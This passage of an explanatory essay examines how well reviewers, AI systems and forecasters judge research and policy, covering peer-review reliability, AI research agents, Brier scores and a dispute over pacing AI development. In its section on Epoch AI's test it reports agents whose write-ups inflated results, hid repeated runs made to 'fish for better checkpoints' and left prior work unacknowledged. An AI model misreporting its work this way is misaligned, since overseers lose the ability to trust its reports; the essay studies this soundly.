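where V is the variance in quality between proposals, as reviewers on average see it, and N is the variance of individual reviews around that average. If V is 1 and N is 1.5, reliability is 0.4. Among the best proposals alone, V might be only 0.1, and reliability would fall to about 0.06 even though the reviewers were as careful as before. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

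In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analyse 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, they estimate the reliability of a single review at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they include only small groups of top-rated applications, their estimates are low and sometimes exactly zero. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to tell strong applications apart, but not that they cannot recognize weak ones.

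Averaging more reviews improves reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

When r is 0.08, reliability is about 0.2 with three reviewers and about 0.5 with twelve. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, found almost exactly these values when 412 scientists assessed 48 NIH proposals. NIH had funded half of the proposals immediately and the other half only after revision, and the reviewers saw the original versions. Reaching 0.5 would have taken at least 17 reviewers for a proposal's significance, the criterion closest to whether the research is worth doing. Reviewers agreed more about the investigator, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. But agreement doesn't guarantee good judgment, since, as Cortes and Lawrence point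 out, two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to how many references they contained.

Range restriction does not explain all the disagreement, because studies that include rejected applications also find a lot of it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points on which experts differ. Consistent differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so retraining unusual reviewers would achieve little.

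Although some studies find low agreement among reviewers, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement about proposals to a European Union fellowship scheme. The studies use different procedures and statistics, so their results are hard to compare.

### Scores and later results

Reviewers who disagree with one another could still, on average, favour the projects that turn out best. Two analyses of the same NIH records reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether they do.

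The earlier analysis, from 2015, covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, where 0 is the best. Compared with other grants from the same field and year, grants that scored about ten points worse produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These figures are adjusted for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution. Without those adjustments, the gap in citations was about 20%, so most of the reviewers' apparent foresight did not come from favoring applicants who were already successful.

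Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

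Both conclusions can be true because citations vary so widely. In the full set of grants, the median was 116 citations, the mean 291 and the standard deviation 574. An average difference of 15% is valuable to an agency with thousands of grants, but it is little help in predicting which of two good applications will do better. Fang and colleagues also accept that reviewers have some ability to separate good proposals from bad ones over the full range of scores. Their criticism concerns scores between 3 and 20, where many funding decisions now fall.

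Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in the NeurIPS follow-up, which compared the 2014 review scores with citations seven years later. They used a logarithmic scale for citations so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

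Range restriction could account for much of this difference. Suppose the correlation across all submissions is 0.3, scores and logarithmic citations follow bell curves, and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones, without any change in the reviewers' skill. The first figure matches the measured value. The second is 0.10 above the measured value of 0.05, or about two standard errors, so the evidence that skill declines at the top is only suggestive. Either way, the committee could not have used its scores to tell which accepted papers would become influential.

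Answers to other questions on the review form predicted citations slightly better. Reviewers' guesses about whether an accepted paper could have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had one of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite.

### What citations leave out

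All these tests treat citations as a measure of value. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations do not capture a paper's use in industry, influence on public policy or contribution to public education. Citation counts also depend on the size of the field and how long the paper has been available. A flawed paper may be cited many times by its critics. Few papers may cite a careful negative result, even if it saves other laboratories from pursuing an approach that doesn't work.

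A low correlation with citations can therefore mean that reviewers judged badly or that they were judging something else. A NeurIPS reviewer who gave a high score to a rigorous but narrow paper may have followed the instructions, since the conference asked about impact separately. Even when scores do predict citations, reviewers and later readers may share a taste for fashionable topics, in which case the scores would predict popularity but not lasting value.

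### Projects that never happened

To know whether a funder chose well, we would also need to know what the rejected projects would have produced. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines 227 successful applications out of 2,063. The other 1,836 have no comparable results. Some of those teams may have found money elsewhere, but differences in timing and budget would affect the comparison. Cortes and Lawrence could follow rejected papers only because the research was already done. They traced 680 of 1,264, and the most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

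The benefit of funding a project is the difference between what it produces with the grant and what it would have produced without it, and nobody observes both. A strong laboratory might have done the work anyway. If a project would produce 200 citations with a grant and 180 without one, the grant adds 20. Another project that would produce 100 with a grant and none without it would be a better use of the money, although the records would show fewer citations.

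Unfunded projects may also differ in kind from funded ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert evaluators. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that averaging scores, as funders usually do, adds to this bias because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. The penalty could be justified if novel projects fail more often, but a funder that rejects them can't learn whether they do.

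### Funding by lottery

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among these at random or by its programme priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Supporters of lotteries mainly want to save reviewers' time and avoid arbitrary distinctions, but researchers could also compare how equally rated winners and losers later fared to measure what the money achieved.

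To test whether reviewers were right to exclude low-rated proposals, a funder would have to support some of them, which a lottery confined to the top 20% would not do. It might fund a random 50 of 100 highly rated proposals and a random 10 of 100 poorly rated ones. The funded projects would give a fair estimate of how each whole group would have performed, but some money would go to projects that experts think are weak. The trial would also need nearly 800 funded projects, and years of waiting, to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between scores and outcomes.

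NeurIPS ran something close to a small trial in 2021, when it accepted a paper if either of two committees wanted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw. It published about 200 papers that one committee had rejected and 99 that both had accepted. Because both groups appeared at the same conference, comparing their influence would show whether a second committee's approval predicts greater influence, though with so few papers only a fairly large difference would be detectable. A trial of this kind would still need a measure of value, and randomization does not make citations a better measure.

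### Where the skill runs out

Experts have some skill at choosing research. A correlation of 0.3 between scores and later influence roughly fits the NeurIPS data. With that correlation, a committee would pick the more influential of two random submissions about 60% of the time. If it used the scores to select the top tenth of submissions, those papers would on average be half a standard deviation more influential than the whole pool. That gain is worthwhile when choosing hundreds of papers, but the scores are a weak basis for a single choice.

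Experts' skill at judging research lies mostly in eliminating weak work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The position of the cut-off exaggerates this contrast, because two reviewers can score a poor application very differently and still both reject it. But NeurIPS committees also agreed little on the very best papers, and within the top fifth, NIH scores barely separated the more productive grants from the less productive.

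The foundation's hardest choice among influenza projects would fall in that range. Reviewers could probably help it discard a badly designed vaccine study. But these records give no evidence that a few reviewers could reliably tell a sound project with a 5% chance of success from one with a 3% chance, although that difference would decide where the money went.

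## Can AI systems choose research directions?

If human experts are good mainly at discarding weak proposals, an AI could improve on them without being a perfect judge of research. Whether current systems do so depends on the task. Choosing and pursuing a research direction involves solving problems that somebody has posed, proposing ideas, predicting which ideas will work, and steering a programme over time, including deciding when to give up on an approach. The celebrated mathematical results of 2026 are mostly evidence that AI can solve posed problems.

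### Problems that people chose

Mathematicians had posed the open problems in OpenAI's October release, and the company gave them to its model. The Riemann hypothesis, which was resolved in November, dates from 1859. AI can rank open problems, and Leech and colleagues report that the October results cover 90 of the "top 500" problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. But this ranking only orders problems that people had already found interesting enough to write down.

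People may also have steered some of the work. OpenAI has said that its result on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the model used far more than the usual three hours of computing. If so, a person or an AI system had to decide that this problem deserved the extra effort. Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders cannot see how much guidance the model received on the rest.

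AI systems have also been tested on machine-learning research. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting up to eight days, in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The company cautions that the resulting methods may not work at a larger scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let their agents make more of the decisions. The agents proposed both training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, people had chosen the ten kinds of misbehaviour and the benchmarks that measured them.

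### Ideas before and after execution

Proposing ideas is harder to assess because an idea can look good and then fail. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 43 expert researchers carried out ideas written either by other experts or by a language model. The organizers assigned the ideas at random, so the researchers could not pick the ones they liked. Reviewers scored each idea before anyone had tried it and again when the project was finished. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

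| Criterion | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness (6.00 to 4.83). Afterwards they scored lower (4.13 to 4.78), but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

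How the AI ideas were selected may explain part of the drop. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most impressive of thousands of ideas favours those that look better than they are. If real quality and the error in judging it vary by the same amount, about half of a winner's apparent advantage disappears on average when someone tests the idea. The ranker was a program and the reviewers were people, so selection explains the drop only to the extent that the same features misled both.

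The ground truth here is reviewers' opinion of a finished project, which is much better than their opinion of a proposal because they can see the experimental results. But it doesn't measure whether anyone later builds on the work. The AI ideas also came from a system that is now at least eighteen months old.

How much ideas differ from one another also matters to a research programme, but scoring them separately does not measure this. A hundred good proposals for the same experiment are of little use to a funder. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the overall distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers. Published papers are a convenient reference, though they omit ideas that researchers tried without success or never tried.

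### Predicting which idea will work

A laboratory that could predict results would waste fewer experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and predict which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf frontier models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers.

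Training appears to help models predict which research ideas will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past comparisons of ideas matched or beat frontier models. The data came from public leaderboards, which record how well methods score on standard tests. These records can contain errors and omit most of the failures that researchers never reported. The study covers only language processing and has not yet shown that the predictions help anyone choose projects.

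*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The researchers collected more than 2,600 experimental records from nine settings, representing over 171,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in a setting improved its predictions for new ones there, raising the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. The researchers then had agents run several rounds of experiments in which they could test only some of their candidate changes. The best improvement was 15.8% larger when a model with lessons from the same setting picked the candidates, and 11.6% larger when the lessons came from other settings. Adding such lessons could improve the rankings more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

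All three studies use a measured score as the ground truth, which is more objective than a reviewer's opinion. But someone first has to decide whether the score is worth raising, and a model that predicted every benchmark result correctly could still give a laboratory no help with that decision.

### Training for taste

Researchers call the ability to recognize worthwhile problems "taste", and several groups tried in 2026 to train models to have it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as a measure of the scientific community's judgment. The researchers train one model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They then use its ratings to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing ideas with high potential impact.

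The studies of human reviewers showed that citations miss much of what makes research valuable. The judge may also learn to recognize impressive results instead of promising questions, because abstracts usually report findings, whereas a funder has to choose before there are any.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also use citations but pair each idea with its research goal. They train a reward model to predict an idea's impact and use it to train an idea generator. To test the generator, they compare each new idea with a historical one for the same goal, weighting the comparison by how heavily the historical idea was cited. Using the reward model for this test would be circular, since the generator was trained to score well on it. The trained generator did better than the original model, but the ideas were compared only as descriptions.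 In the experiment with 43 researchers, AI ideas also looked better than human ones when judged from descriptions, but not after people carried them out.

Other projects use different standards. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) aims to generate proposals that match later research. A model that did this perfectly would predict what researchers will do, whether or not they should do it, and would get no credit for proposing a good direction that everyone neglected. *TIGER* (2026) learns from researchers' own taste to generate ideas tailored to them. Such a system could be a useful assistant, but it could also reproduce its user's blind spots.

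### Reinventing a hidden method

The studies above test ideas or predictions separately from the rest of research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested an entire project. It asked two agents to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

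On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its technique also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. If a useless technique's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Both agents also described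 their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

A program could have caught some of this by counting the runs and recalculating the scores, but it took someone who knew the field to recognize that a supposedly new mechanism was old. People therefore had to check the work carefully, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

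The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, but probably because they had seen the SDPO paper in training, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched SDPO's original score, so some of the shortfall in the main experiment may have come from poor execution rather than poor ideas.

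The standard was also demanding. Epoch AI could pick SDPO in hindsight as one method that had succeeded, and human teams told to invent something comparable on the same budget might usually fail too.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents without a target score. In a "shadow evaluation", researchers with an unpublished paper give an agent the paper's central question, and the agent tries to answer it without seeing their work. The researchers then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

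One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU credit for each question. The original authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detection paper 1, a "strong reject".

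The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. Their initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early approaches. The reviewers objected to what the agents did with them. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", and the personality traits in them looked hand-picked. For the detection question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on that question, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A proof assistant would reject the same inference, since a few failures do not establish a claim about every possible signal, but it could not have identified which signal to try next.

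Both agents abandoned ideas too early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly based on tests on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining 110 hours.

A negative result from a small test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%. If the test detects a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers it to 4%. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but an agent has to know its field to judge how sensitive its test is.

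The agents also received good criticism and made little use of it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts later did, mixed in with minor ones. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. Two bad papers are not enough to establish this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

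Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed the study or interpreted its results. The team tried to limit this influence by publishing the reviews and most of the logs, and by repeating the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. Sol used more realistic data but made no novel contribution, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The team did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's experiment.

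Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents misrepresented their results to make them more appealing. Opus 4.8 dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence did not support them. Epoch AI's agents behaved worse, perhaps because they had a numerical score to inflate.

### Results from November

AI companies have since released stronger models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The available November results still show a gap on open-ended work. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research challenges that give agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

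Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in the October round. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted such tasks, including the two newest leading models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks range from graphic design to planning research projects, so the overall results do not measure research judgment separately.

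### Missing judgment or missing feedback

These failures could mean that models lack something essential to research judgment. They could also mean that training has rewarded what a program can score, such as working code and correct proofs, and has given models little feedback on which projects were worth pursuing.

The agents failed even when they had useful feedback, which is the best evidence for a deeper deficiency. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to improve the instructions and tools that the agents used. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research. Some team members attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck to their early conclusions too firmly.

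Mathematics supports the other explanation. Proving a hard theorem requires many choices about which intermediate results to try and when to abandon an approach, and AI systems now make these choices well enough to solve famous problems. Because a checker can verify whether a proof succeeded, training can reward the choices that led to it. The prediction studies also fit this explanation, since records of past experiments improved models' forecasts and some of the improvement carried over to new settings.

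One supporting example that Kirgis and colleagues cite is also outdated now. Earlier frontier models failed to improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with written notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. A game gives much clearer feedback than research does, but the result makes it harder to argue that language models cannot learn from their own failures.

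A lack of feedback therefore seems the better explanation, at least for projects that last days. Supplying that feedback would be expensive but possible. A thousand projects with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed would cost up to $3 million in model usage, plus computing for the experiments. Grading them would be harder, because careful reviews took experts days. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that they give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

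A model can learn the wrong things even from expert grades. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an AI on human approval concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A model trained to satisfy those physicists would have learned to propose research on the aether.

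Feedback is scarcest for long research programmes. A company could run a thousand five-year programmes in parallel, but it would wait five years for the first complete results, and by then the models that made the early decisions would be long out of date.

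## How can strategic and policy advice be judged?

After five years, a company could at least examine the papers and software that an AI-run research programme had produced, but strategic advice often leaves much less to examine. Suppose an adviser tells a finance ministry that a large bank has a 70% chance of failing within a year without a rescue and a 10% chance with one. The ministry pays for a rescue, and the bank survives. Its survival is weak evidence that the adviser was right, because a bank that didn't need rescuing would have survived too. If the bank had failed, the adviser could fairly have replied that events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Nobody will learn what would have happened without the rescue, so the ministry can't test the 70% estimate that led it to spend the money.

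Advice can change the event it predicts. If a warning that a bank will fail leaks, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If people heed a warning about an epidemic, they may prevent it and make the warning look mistaken.

The verdict on advice can also depend on when people judge it. Restrictions on chip exports might hold back a rival country's AI industry for three years but lead that country to build a stronger chip industry of its own. Advice to impose the restrictions could then look wise after three years and foolish after ten.

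### The Brier score

Scoring many forecasts instead of one reduces the role of luck, provided the forecasts are given as numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that researchers now also use for political ones. If a forecaster assigns probability p to an event, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the true chance of an event is 60%, a forecaster who reports 60% will score 0.24 on average, while one who reports 80% will score 0.28.

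| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The accurate report has the better average score for any true chance q, because the average is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. But the gap of 0.04 cannot be seen in a single event. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. After 20 independent events of this kind, that forecaster still has an equal or better total about one time in four. Researchers would need about 190 events for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and few advisers make that many comparable recommendations in a career.

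Rewards can also encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. If a prize goes to whoever scores better on one event, a contestant who knows the chance is 60% can usually beat a rival who honestly reports 60% by reporting 80%. Comparisons are fair only when everyone answers the same questions, because someone who forecasts only sunrises will have a nearly perfect score.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

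The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept such records for about two decades. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were barely more accurate than if they had given each answer an equal chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

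Later tournaments were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had teams compete to forecast the answers to hundreds of questions about world events, most of which would be settled within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of the "superforecasters", each year's top 2% of volunteers, kept that status the next year, whereas very few would have kept it by luck alone. An hour of training in probability also improved volunteers' accuracy by about 10%.

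These results show that forecasting is a skill and that a long enough record can identify people who have it. But in Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and strategic advice often concerns periods at least that long.

### AI forecasters

An AI system can build a track record much faster than a person, because it can answer thousands of questions in a day. A fair test uses events that haven't happened yet, since a model may have read about the outcomes of older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in ForecastBench, which compares language models with people. In October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Under Brier's formula, a forecaster who is always 14 percentage points off the true chance scores about 0.02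 worse on average than one who always knows it. Models had already overtaken typical members of the public.

The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.5, so the best AI forecasts are probably now about as good as those of very skilled people on short-range questions with clear answers. That would make AI useful to an adviser who wants to know whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by June, but it would not show that AI gives good advice about whether to propose the treaty.

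### What forecasts leave out

Forecast scoring can test the parts of advice that predict events with set dates and clear outcomes. These predictions supply some of the probabilities in the expected-value formula, but no event will show that an adviser valued economic growth too highly or failed to think of a better policy.

Many of the probabilities also concern actions that nobody takes. The bank's adviser made one forecast with a rescue and one without, but only the forecast for the chosen action gets scored. An adviser who wants the rescue can therefore write 95% instead of 70% in the no-rescue forecast, which won't be scored if the rescue goes ahead. The ministry could remove that incentive by using a lottery, with a small chance of doing the opposite of what it thinks best. Either forecast might then be tested, but few governments would let a bank fail for that purpose.

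Advisers can make long-range claims easier to test by naming early signs. Someone who expects export controls to work could forecast the rival's chip output for each of the next three years. These forecasts could be scored, but people would still have to judge how strong low output in the third year is as evidence about the tenth.

### Six weeks or three days

A dispute about AI policy in late 2026 shows that forecasts can answer only a small part of a strategic question. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to slow down improvements in AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November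 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that define it. Amodei called this delay "very substantial".

A day later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a much smaller number. In the group's modelling, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

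Both descriptions could be right, because they measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between leading US companies, which is rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Lifland's figure concerns the date when AI becomes dangerous, and Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

A calculation far cruder than the AI Futures Project's model illustrates how 42 days can shrink to two or three. Suppose the new model would speed up AI research by a fraction g, and the delay's only effect is that researchers use the old model for 42 more days. They then miss out on work that would have taken 42·g days at the old speed. At the new speed, they need

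42 · g / (1 + g) days

to catch up. If the new model makes research 6% faster, the final delay is 2.4 days. If it makes research 50% faster, the delay is 14 days. If research had stopped completely, the delay would be the full 42 days.

A proof assistant could check this formula but not the value of g. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to establish such a value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to the company's internal evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily make their own estimate.

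Lifland and colleagues think their model's estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, a correction based on their own judgment.

Other assumptions concern how people behave. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which an estimate for the delayed training run alone would leave out. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". If several rivals also delayed training, the total effect could be much larger than the estimate, but if none did and a rival reached dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not change that date at all. A count of days also doesn't measure improvements in security and alignment, which were the stated purpose of the delay.

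Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result is a useful check on the calculation, but it relies on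 the same forecasting model, so it is not independent evidence for the assumptions.

The main claims in the dispute would need very different kinds of evidence to settle them.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will start the training run by 31 January 2027 | The start date |
| Another leading company will announce a similar delay by June 2027 | Company announcements |
| The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days | A comparison with a world that had no delay |
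| One or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk | A comparison of worlds with faster and slower progress |
| Pausing AI development would be undesirable | Forecasts of the consequences, and agreement on how to value them |

Forecasters could be scored on the first two claims within months, but the strategy depends mostly on the other three. Even if everyone agreed on when AI became dangerous, nobody could tell whether that date had shifted by three days, because forecasts of it are uncertain by far more than that. Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy" of building advanced AI carefully in order to influence the industry. People can examine the decisions in that record, but to know whether the strategy reduced the total risk, they would have to know how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

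The two sides also weigh goals differently, and a better estimate of g would not resolve that disagreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges many reasons to control the timing of AI development but focuses on minimizing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Amodei also wants to reduce the risks, but gives weight to AI's benefits and to preventing authoritarian states from building it first. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China.

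### A limit on perplexity

Companies might avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a limit that outsiders can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure for this on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict unseen text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on ability would be a loss that models could not get below.

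Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central part of the plan. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, soon made a similar appeal for AI companies to agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

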